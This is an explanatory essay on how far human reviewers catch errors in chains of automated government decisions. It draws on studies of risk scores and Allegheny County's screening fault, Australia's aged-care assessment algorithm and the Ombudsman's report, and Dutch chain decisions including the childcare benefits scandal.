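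Green and Chen isolated this effect by simulating what would have happened if the scores had improved people's predictions without changing their attitude to risk. The loan rejection rate would have been 14.9%, but with the change in attitude it was 23.2%, so the extra caution reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. In the same comparison for defendants, the change in attitude widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points, from 5.6 to 7.5, although detention fell in both groups. The participants seemed unaware of this change. Those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

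The participants were members of the public making pretend decisions, and the experiment tested how people weigh risk, not whether they notice errors. It still shows that an upstream score can distort a later decision even when the score is accurate, because it draws attention to whatever it measures. A reviewer who sees Irene's need score might think less about her daughter's exhaustion if the form gives no points for it.

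Professionals may react less strongly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. Judges have some reason to be wary. In research the review cites, six American pretrial tools scored 0.64 to 0.73 on the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not, such a tool gives the first a higher score about two times out of three. There is little evidence, however, on when judges' overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse.

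### Reviewers who can check the facts

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program estimates each child's risk of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again, and shows staff the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the program marks the report for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it. After the launch in August 2016, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the program was calculating scores from incomplete histories. The error entered at the start of the chain, passed through a calculation and sometimes a threshold, and reached staff as an ordinary-looking number.

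De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and analysed the decisions on 11,802 reports. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory mark at about the same rate however low the displayed score, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the reports in the 11 to 15 range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the staff had good reason to investigate.

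Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory mark and 57% of those that had it by mistake, a modest difference. Many families therefore went through an investigation after a fault had put them over the threshold, though some would have faced one anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of reports overall.

This was an analysis of past decisions, not an experiment, so it cannot separate the reasons the staff did as well as they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues put most weight on access to information. Staff had details from the call and time to check the county's records, where a family's history was correct even while the program was treating parts of it as zero. They had also learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to interpret a raw file. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

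The screen did not show the data behind the score. If it had displayed "previous reports: 0", staff might have discovered the fault. They might also have believed the zero and not opened the records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. More output from the same program gives a reviewer more information, but no independent way to check it. The staff seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software was broken. If another agency had used the same scores, the staff's corrections would not have helped it unless someone passed them on.

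Lee and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on real admissions decisions. In the 2021–22 round, officers at the university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed substantially. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and background details that the models did not use.

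This is reassuring about arbitrary differences between models, but it does not show that the officers could catch errors. Neither model was known to be worse than the other, and officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. The university also never used a score to admit, reject or route anyone automatically, so the result may not apply to chains that use triage.

Knowing more about a person can also leave a reviewer more room for prejudice. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues in Allegheny County, where the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases staff chose to investigate was 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. But they also describe Albright's research in Kentucky, where a bail reform had introduced recommendations based on risk scores. Judges there were more likely to override the recommendation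 and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

### Where reviewers look

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were supposed to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. This was thorough but saved no work, and they could do it only because they had the students' answers. A reviewer who receives only "level 3" cannot redo the assessment.

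Participants also suggested concentrating on a subset, such as tests with no points or full points, unusual answers, and students who had failed because the system gave them too few points. The last idea would suit a benefits chain, because a small error in a score does the most damage near a threshold. But reviewers can identify the files near the threshold only if someone gives them the scores.

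Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of HIIG's research on the German lending chain with its traffic-light recommendations in *Crediting Humans*. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study therefore describes how people in the industry understand their work but does not measure how many errors they catch.

One adviser described a couple applying for credit. The husband had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement, and it would easily support them for the ten months until his pension began, but the bank's system treated him as having no income. As with the Allegheny fault, the recommendation was based on incomplete information, and a person who knew the full story could correct it, but here the information was missing because of the form's design. Another banking expert complained that online applications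 have no free-text box for circumstances that the standard fields don't cover. Applicants with unusual circumstances may therefore depend on talking to an employee, and Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants to enter everything alone.

The interviews also contain examples of noise. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a customer who seemed sound because someone else in the same line of business had once defaulted. A researcher had heard of a bank that would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good on paper. Züger and colleagues also suggest that staff could be more cautious if their promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much the bank lends.

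The staff did not always understand the system they were meant to question. Some called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules that management had set. That confusion could easily make a reviewer too deferential. She will be slower to challenge the red light if she thinks it comes from a machine that has found subtle patterns in millions of loans than if she knows it comes from a rule about current income.

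### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who ran the loan and detention experiment with Chen, thinks governments expect far too much of reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption most research contradicts.

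Green argues that agencies buy algorithms because they want better predictions than their staff can make, then ask the same staff to judge whether those predictions are right, which is harder than making a prediction oneself. He cites studies of the usual remedies in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. He also cites Fussey and Murray's research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

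Reviewers may also make a bad system politically acceptable. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no point in using a score that must not change any sentences, and the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter if it does change some.

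Green also gives an example of the blame-shifting that worried Wagner. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators, who had not chosen to buy it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although according to Green he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green mentions the child-welfare result briefly as an exception and contrasts it with a study by Kiani and colleagues, in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. A plausible explanation for the exception is that staff in Allegheny County could look up the right facts when the program had the wrong ones, whereas much of Green's evidence concerns people who have to judge the quality of a prediction, often with little or no information of their own. A person can see that a statistical model has missed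 a family's history without being better than the model at forecasting.

Irene's case is like Allegheny's. A careful reader can see that the note about her buttons contradicts the box marked "independent". But no document in Tomas's file would reveal that his true need is 62 instead of 58, because nobody made an identifiable mistake. A reviewer could order another assessment, but her own impression of the file might easily be less accurate than the score. Green's pessimism is therefore more convincing about reviewers who second-guess scores than about those who check facts.

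The two papers also draw different lessons for policy. Green argues that if officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue, in effect, that staff need the freedom to contradict any system because any system can develop a fault. Green's advice works for defects that officials know about, but Allegheny County could not have withdrawn its program over a fault it had not yet found. But good results from experienced staff with access to calls and records do not justify relying on someone like Paul, who has neither the notes nor the time. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their own form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and the contrast between these studies supports him.

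He also thinks better design might help somewhat. One promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation, much as the workshop participants did when they graded the tests themselves. For this to work at the end of a chain, reviewers need the original facts and the authority to act on what they find, which officials in Australia's home care programme lack.

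### The missing experiment

None of these studies placed reviewers at the end of a chain of separate systems and measured how many upstream errors they caught. Green and Chen, and Lee and colleagues, each tested responses to a single score. Züger and colleagues examined a real chain but did not count errors. The Allegheny study came closest, since the fault passed through several automated steps, but all of them were within one agency and the staff could consult its records. The assumption that a reviewer catches half of the errors is therefore only a convenience for the arithmetic, and the true figure could be much lower for a reviewer who sees only a category.

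A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take closed files, plant known errors in the first step and run the later programs. They could then randomly assign reviewers to see only the final result, the result and the score, or both of these along with the original answers and notes. Some reviewers could also telephone an actor playing the applicant. The files should include cases without errors, because otherwise a reviewer who changed every result would seem to have caught every error.

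## What happens when officials may not change the result?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could usually set aside a score that did not fit the facts, but officials in Support at Home, Australia's home care programme for older people, generally cannot. Since 1 November 2025 they have had to accept the funding level that a government computer program, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), calculates from a person's assessment, even when they consider that level clinically wrong. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. The department defends fixed rules as a fair way to share limited money.

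### From the interview to the waiting list

Suppose Irene applies in Australia. She can phone the government's My Aged Care line or ask her doctor to refer her, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). Under the department's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), staff register and screen her, give her referral a priority category and triage it before the main assessment. She may then wait some time for a visit. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

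The assessor works for one of the organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year government contracts. During the interview, the assessor enters information about Irene's mobility, cognition, daily life and wider circumstances, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. The assessor can also use any of 11 validated clinical tools, such as a depression scale.

The first algorithm turns these entries into a funding classification. The department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers. The first covers what Irene can do for herself, the second covers how well the help she already has meets her needs, and the third covers "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The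 Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that give each factor a numerical weight. The algorithm may place Irene in one of eight ongoing levels of Support at Home or in the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or she may qualify for neither.

A second official, the assessment delegate, issues the formal decision. Sam Rae, the Minister for Aged Care, said the delegate first checks the data against the assessor's notes (department transcript, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). A careful delegate could therefore notice that Irene's daughter does up her buttons and that the answer about dressing is wrong.

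A separate algorithm sets her priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In the invented version of Irene's chain, the priority program used her funding level. It is unclear whether the Australian algorithm does the same or uses only the assessor's entries. If it uses only the entries, fixing the answer about dressing could correct both results, and a flaw in the funding formula would not affect her place in the queue. If it also uses the funding level, a person placed one level too low might also wait longer. In either case, the two algorithms form a chain, because the first determines who qualifies for Support at Home, and only people in Support at Home need a priority category.

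Irene then receives a notice of decision and a support plan, which summarises her needs, goals and approved services. Aged Care Decisions, a commercial guide, compares the classification to the size of a budget, which she and her care provider can spend on any mix of the approved services. She has to wait for the funding before they can spend it.

### What a mistake costs

The annual budgets range from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to the Hindustan Times. The steps between levels average about A$9,600 but vary in size, so a person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, or roughly A$100 to A$385 of care a week.

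A mistake about priority can cost someone more than a classification that is too low, at least in the first year. If a person received no funding during a ten-month wait, the missing care would be worth about A$8,900 at level 1 and A$65,000 at level 8. However, the wait eventually ends, while a classification that is too low can cost someone money for years.

### How assessors lost the override

The IAT grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which in 2021 recommended replacing Australia's two existing assessment programmes with a single process. In a three-month trial from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new tool. The department used the results to develop the classification system, and asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough for that.

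Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining anyone's funding, and called it prudent to begin that way. It said the department's option of leaving the final funding decision to a human was important to its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that human. The consultants also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for them, and assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial.

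Assessors lost the final say when the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect on 1 November 2025. They had to restart some assessments already under way, according to the department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026). Just before the change, the department published a new edition of its manual and prepared a script for phone calls to the assessment organisations. According to the script, an assessor who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the IAT's result.

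The department's legal reason for the restriction was its advice that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level, left no room for an official to choose another. Its policy reason was that the restriction would make outcomes "consistent and equitable". The script presented the restriction as a clarification, but the accompanying question-and-answer sheet included a blunter question about how the department could know the algorithm was right when it was taking away assessors' clinical judgment. The suggested answer cited the trial data, the assessors' role in filling in the tool, and the department's plans to monitor and update the algorithm.

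Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site, reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the department did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. A phone call on the eve of the change counts, at best, as what Arnstein called informing.

### What officials could still do

The NSW Ombudsman had warned about software that gives officials no way to change a result they are allowed to change. Australian assessors have the opposite problem. Their software still has an override function, which prompts them for a reason, but they may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department said it would monitor overrides and take up any breaches of the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be supportive while people adjusted.

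Assessors may still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, including end-of-life care and restorative care, which helps people regain their abilities. There is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can choose culturally appropriate tools. According to Social Mag, assessors also help prepare the support plan and approve services, but only within the limits the algorithm's result sets.

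Officials can also correct facts. If they find an error after the decision, the delegate has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. A delegate like Leila could therefore still correct Irene's answer about dressing if she had the notes and enough time.

A delegate could do much less for a person whose answers are accurate but whose result is wrong. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. If the assessor had recorded her condition correctly, a delegate had no entry to fix.

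The government acknowledged a similar problem in June 2026. Rae announced a temporary pathway to give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority, because the disease is rare and patients deteriorate very rapidly. He also said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities in general, and gave the department three months to review it. The opposition called the pathway an admission that the tool was failing, while Rae called it part of continuous improvement. A minister had to change the rules to achieve what a clinician with the power to override the tool might have done for one patient on the day of the assessment. However, the rule change helps every patient with the disease, including those whose assessor would not have intervened.

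### Complaints and reviews

On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Older Persons Advocacy Network said requests for information and advocacy had risen by 50% in three months. The Ombudsman announced his investigation in April. Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it and described human oversight, transparency and review as essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*).

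An applicant who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and in June Rae said that about 0.5 per cent of assessments led to a request. Assessors completed more than 130,000 assessments in the March quarter, which would lead to about 650 requests at that rate.

This figure of half a per cent is not a reliable error rate. People often don't know how the scoring produced their result, and the appeals process can be cumbersome and stressful, according to the Hindustan Times. Irene might never ask for a review because she doesn't know that anyone ticked "independent".

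Aged Care Guide, writing while the Ombudsman's investigation was open, gives outcomes that add up to 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they affirmed or altered. The proportion of mistakes among all decisions is probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it. The withdrawals are hard to interpret. An applicant may withdraw because an official has already fixed the problem, or because the process has worn them out.

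### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found problems with both the system's administration and the law behind it. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and perhaps still did not understand them. A year earlier, the department had assured the assessment organisations that the restriction rested on clear legal guidance. Anderson accepted that current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result. One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

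He also found that the public could not tell how answers became results. Without more transparency, he wrote, the IAT was a "technological black box". In an October 2025 email, an official had told colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are defensible, because rules and regression equations are simple enough for experts to check, but outsiders could not check equations that the department had not published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results.

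UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage of the ombudsman's 104-page report, says the department gave the impression that its trials and consultations had covered the current model, when they had covered earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required. This is a serious gap because the system's defenders rely on trained assessors to enter accurate information. Social Mag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

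Anderson also compared the system with the lessons of Robodebt, a scheme in which the government averaged people's annual income across the year and demanded repayment of welfare debts that many of them did not owe. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended that where government automates decisions, people should be able to seek review and get explanations in plain language, and the business rules and algorithms should be public. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation. The comparison is fair as a criticism of secrecy and weak oversight, but it does not show that the IAT miscalculates people's needs as Robodebt miscalculated their debts.

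Anderson's investigation could not show that either. He called many of the results inappropriate, according to Orange City Life, but he did not test whether they were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong.

### The department's case

The department's central argument is about fairness between applicants. Money for aged care is limited, so a generous decision for one person can leave less for the next. Rae told ABC Radio National that the rules had to be the same for everyone, whichever organisation carried out the assessment. He called the assessment subjective and the application of the rules objective. On this view, a person has already exercised judgment at the interview, and an override would let more subjective judgment undo equal treatment under the rules.

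Rae also compared the IAT with the old system, under which some people had waited ten months just for an assessment and about A$4 billion in funding had gone unspent. By June 2026 the median wait was consistently under a month. He denied that the government had introduced the algorithm to save money, and pointed out that spending on aged care had risen by more than 40% in four years.

In reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited about 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the classification algorithm. It could also say that it has now published information about how the algorithm works, and that its process keeps the kind of human review best supported by evidence. The delegate compares entries with notes, much as the Allegheny staff compared a score with a family's records. The department has ruled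 out overriding a score when the facts are agreed, and Green's doubts about reviewers are most convincing in those cases.

Shorter waits are a real gain, but they don't depend on a ban on overrides. A single process and better software could speed up most assessments even if officials changed a few results. The trial data have a more basic limitation. With enough assessments, they can show how people answer the questions and how many would fall into each level, but they cannot show on their own that the money at level 4 buys the care that people at level 4 need.

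According to the Hindustan Times, the best way to test the tool would be to assess many people, see what care they need, and check whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. The newspaper found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support people would need, based on their answers. The newspaper also warned that the error rates of the 11 clinical tools compound when combined, although the effect on any one applicant depends on how many the assessor uses. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

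The department has also attributed wrong results to the people who enter the data. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports Ryan's reply that the department had "missed the point". The article also objects to forbidding assessors to correct mistakes and then holding them responsible. Wagner feared that employees in quasi-automated systems would be put in this position. Assessors are responsible for the data they enter, but they cannot reasonably be held responsible for a formula they may not overrule.

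### Consistency or discretion?

People with the same needs can receive different funding even when one formula applies to everyone, because two assessors may score the same person differently. Rae himself described the assessment as subjective. Tomas had a one-in-three chance of ending up a level too low because of this variation alone, and banning overrides does not reduce it. An override might not help him either, because a delegate's impression of his needs could be as uncertain as his score.

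The case for discretion is stronger when the formula is based on few similar cases. A sample of 22,002 people will include very few with a rare disease, so the data provide little evidence of how quickly such people get worse. A neurologist or an experienced nurse may know this well. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the clinician has relevant information that the program lacks, and the ban prevents her from using it.

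The ban may also shift discretion to assessors instead of removing it. Many assessment questions require judgment, and an assessor who expects the result to be too low could describe an applicant's difficulties more severely. Nothing suggests that this is common, but it would be harder to detect than an override, which leaves a written reason. The department could also use recorded overrides to find where its formula fails. If delegates kept raising the level of people with the same disease, analysts would have reason to check how the formula treats that disease.

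If the budget is fixed, overrides that give some people more funding make others, who had no part in the decision, wait longer or receive less. Suppose delegates in one region move 50 people up one level, at the average step of about A$9,600. That costs about A$480,000 a year, enough to fund nearly 45 people at level 1. Applicants with persistent families might also win more overrides than people who live alone, like Irene.

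The wording of an override therefore matters. The phrase "clinically inappropriate" in Anderson's proposal sets a test that a delegate could meet with evidence about a disease or disability. "Not in the older person's best interests" is much broader, because almost anyone who needs care would be better off with a larger budget. The department's concern about consistency is more convincing against the broader phrase.

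### The changes under way

The department only noted Anderson's recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government had announced in July 2026 that assessors could refer decisions to the department if they thought them wrong, but Anderson doubted that this would be enough, according to UA.News. Referral would keep the power to change results in one place, which should make exceptions more consistent. But it would take the decision away from the people who had met the applicant, and might add another wait.

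On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report came out, the government announced another way to have certain decisions reviewed. EconoTimes reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027. How much it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional and on whether the reviewer can depart from section 81-10, since a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria to the same facts will reach the same result.

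Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the algorithm. A Senate committee's interim report in November 2026 called for immediate legislation to allow such overrides, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil says the committee also found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care and drove up costs. That finding goes further than the Ombudsman, who criticised the system but did not measure how often it was wrong.

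The government has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish it and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could take a sample of completed assessments, have clinicians judge each person's needs without seeing the algorithm's result, and compare the clinicians' judgments with the algorithm's results. Where the two differed, the reviewers would need to find out what care the person later needed, because the clinicians could be wrong too.

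## Does a correction reach every agency that used the wrong data?

When an Australian delegate corrects Irene's answer about dressing, one department controls all the programs that need to run again. In the Netherlands, the next program often belongs to a different agency, with its own staff, records and deadlines. In doctoral research completed in 2018, Marlies van Eck studied how this affects people's legal protection. She found that officials generally looked into objections properly, but that a successful objection could correct one agency's decision without changing the decisions other agencies had based on it.

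### Two Dutch chains

*Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (van Eck, 2019) defines an automated chain decision as a formal decision that a computer makes without direct human intervention, using data processed by other organisations in the chain, and that then influences another agency's decision. Van Eck divided the process into five elements: an agency collects information; programmers turn the law into decision rules; the computer applies the rules to one person and issues a decision; the person may give feedback by complaining, objecting or going to court; and the decision passes to other agencies, which use it in their own decisions. She did field research at two agencies and compared each element with four principles of good administration: fair play, due care, the right of defence and equal treatment.

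One of the agencies was the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays child benefit. After parents register a birth, their municipality's data reaches the SVB, whose computer prepares an application and sends the parents a link to it. If they say a detail is wrong, an official investigates. Officials also handle cases that are too unusual for the software or show signs of fraud. The computer decided 77% of applications on its own, and after an award it did nearly everything until the child turned 18. Parents who phoned reached a team with the authority and software to solve many problems during the call.

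But child benefit is also a condition for a second payment, the child budget, which comes from the Benefits Office of the Tax and Customs Administration. When the SVB refuses child benefit, the parents' application for the child budget also fails. The SVB's helpful phone team cannot award the child budget.

Van Eck's other case was income tax. Computers decide about 90% of the 11 million returns people submit each year, according to van Eck's *No Taxation Without Automation*. The software labels the rest as hard cases, but staff reviewed only some of them, chosen mostly by the risk of fraud. An honest taxpayer with complicated affairs could therefore be labeled a hard case without anyone opening the file.

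The tax administration also uses these calculations to set each person's official income, which it enters in a national database. Where the law requires it, other agencies must use this figure and treat it as correct. For people who don't file a return, the administration takes the figure from reports by employers and benefit agencies. These people receive no decision about the figure at that stage and can first challenge it when another agency uses it to decide something else, such as the size of a benefit.

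### Where a correction stops

One of the two weaknesses Van Eck identified was in the decision rules. The SVB did not provide its rules, and the part of the tax rules she examined was unsuitable for an audit. A citizen could therefore dispute the facts but could not check whether programmers had translated the statute correctly, and a judge could not fully determine whether the decision was lawful. If questions arose, the agency would probably reconstruct the individual decision. That may get one person the right amount, but a faulty rule will keep producing the same mistake for other people.

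The other weakness was in how decisions were passed on between agencies. When a Dutch court annuls a decision, the law treats it as if it had never existed. If the court finds that a parent was entitled to child benefit all along, the SVB can pay it without much difficulty. The next agency then has to reconsider any refusal it based on the annulled decision. Van Eck found that agencies could be reluctant to do this because they feared unforeseen consequences in their IT systems. This fear is understandable, since changing an old award might trigger recalculations for later years or send new data to yet more agencies. But as a result, a parent who wins in court can still miss out on the next agency's payment.

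The first agency may not help either. Van Eck found that authorities did not consider themselves responsible for the later effects of their decisions, and she describes citizens going back and forth between agencies. At the tax administration, specialised employees knew their own tasks but did not have an overview of the whole process or see it from the citizen's point of view.

Noor, an invented employee, shows how these problems combine. Her employer reports her income as €38,000 instead of €28,000, and four agencies use the figure. She notices when the first of them reduces a payment, and it takes her five months to get the figure corrected. The new figure might reach all four agencies within a day, as changes to the national personal records do. But each agency has to reopen a decision it made months ago, and the normal six-week period for objecting has passed. If each agency independently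 has a 90% chance of reopening its decision, Noor still has about a one-in-three chance of keeping at least one wrong decision.

The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But telling them does not revise the decisions they have already made using the wrong data. Van Eck left data protection rules out of her study partly because they cannot annul a decision as an administrative court can.

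Some harm in a chain involves no error that anyone could correct. Suppose four agencies each lawfully reduce Noor's income by €100 a month because of the same change in her circumstances. Each agency may consider its reduction bearable, but Noor loses €400 a month. Van Eck found that agencies did not systematically weigh such cumulative effects. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (2022), Laurie Pel's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines why. It treats these effects as "system accidents", a safety engineering term for losses that occur although no single component has failed. Pel found that the government evaluates individual laws, information chains or organisations. No overall controller looks for problems that arise between them, so these problems do not always reach anyone who could act.

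Neither study measures how often this happens. Van Eck's two cases show how a correction can get stuck, and her fieldwork is at least eight years old. Pel relied on interviews and existing literature, and the computer simulation she designed to explore how ripple effects develop did not work for that purpose.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2012 and 2018, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients of childcare benefits as deliberate fraudsters. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, use the scandal to argue that links between databases can leave an agency unable to understand the reasoning behind its own decisions. In what they call an "infrastructure-level bureaucracy", unlike a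 system-level one, the outcome depends on data exchanged within and between organisations as well as on the agency's own software. An agency that knows its own software well may therefore still not know why a particular citizen looks suspicious.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that Amnesty's researchers found the model's categories included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A high score could send an application to officials for intensive checks, and parents then faced demands for documents and interrupted payments, according to the trade publication BTW Media. BTW Media also says the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory, though this was not a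 finding about every individual file.

In 2020, Dutch journalists revealed that the tax authority had kept secret blacklists for two decades. The lists contained both credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud, and being on one raised a person's risk score, so an unproven tip could make a later application look risky. Parents could not correct the entry because they had no way of finding out why they were on the list. An official who doesn't know whether a score reflects a missing receipt, a nationality or an old rumour has much the same problem, because she cannot tell the parent what to disprove.

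The system also automatically carried incorrect data from one year to the next, and it was easy to make an error in an application, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. When the authority finalised people's entitlements in 2008, it found that half of all applicants had received too much. Because errors carried over, a parent who corrected one year's application would have needed to make sure that the correction reached the following years too. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes such traps as "digital cages", in which the design of information systems shuts people out.

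The tax authority's policy, not the algorithm, determined how much parents had to repay. Under this policy, which critics later called all-or-nothing, a parent who failed to meet even part of the conditions had to return the entire benefit. Suppose a parent received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs. A proportionate demand might have been for €300, but she would have had to repay all €12,000. She would have owed the same amount if an official had picked her file at random.

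It is less clear who was to blame for this policy. The museum calls it the tax authority's interpretation of the law. The Brussels Times' *Political overshooting in the Dutch polder* puts more of the blame on the legislation, which had no hardship clause to let officials distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. It says some single mothers on welfare ended up owing more than €50,000. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry also criticised the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and the press, whose furore over benefit fraud by Bulgarians had helped push officials towards a more aggressive approach.

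These accounts are compatible with Peeters and Widlak's because each explains a different part of the harm. The risk model affected which parents came under scrutiny, and the recovery policy made the consequences ruinous. The hidden entries and copied data made it hard to find the source of a mistake. A better model would have spared some parents, but those it still selected would have faced the same demands.

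### What has changed in the Netherlands?

The risk classification model has been out of use since July 2020, according to a government letter to parliament (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2021). This removed one way of selecting people, but agencies still use each other's data. Van Eck told Radboud Recharge that the Dutch had long been unwilling to face how interdependent their systems were.

Dutch law on automated decisions is changing slowly. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, report that authorities still have no general legal basis for making such decisions. The law leaves the use of algorithms to each authority's discretion unless a specific rule provides otherwise, and parliament has sometimes passed the specific rule only after the algorithm was in use. Agencies that make many decisions, including the tax administration and the student finance agency, still use rule-based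 systems without a human in the process. A newer act on data processing by partnerships gives agencies a legal basis for pooling their data and adds safeguards, but the pooling began before the act existed.

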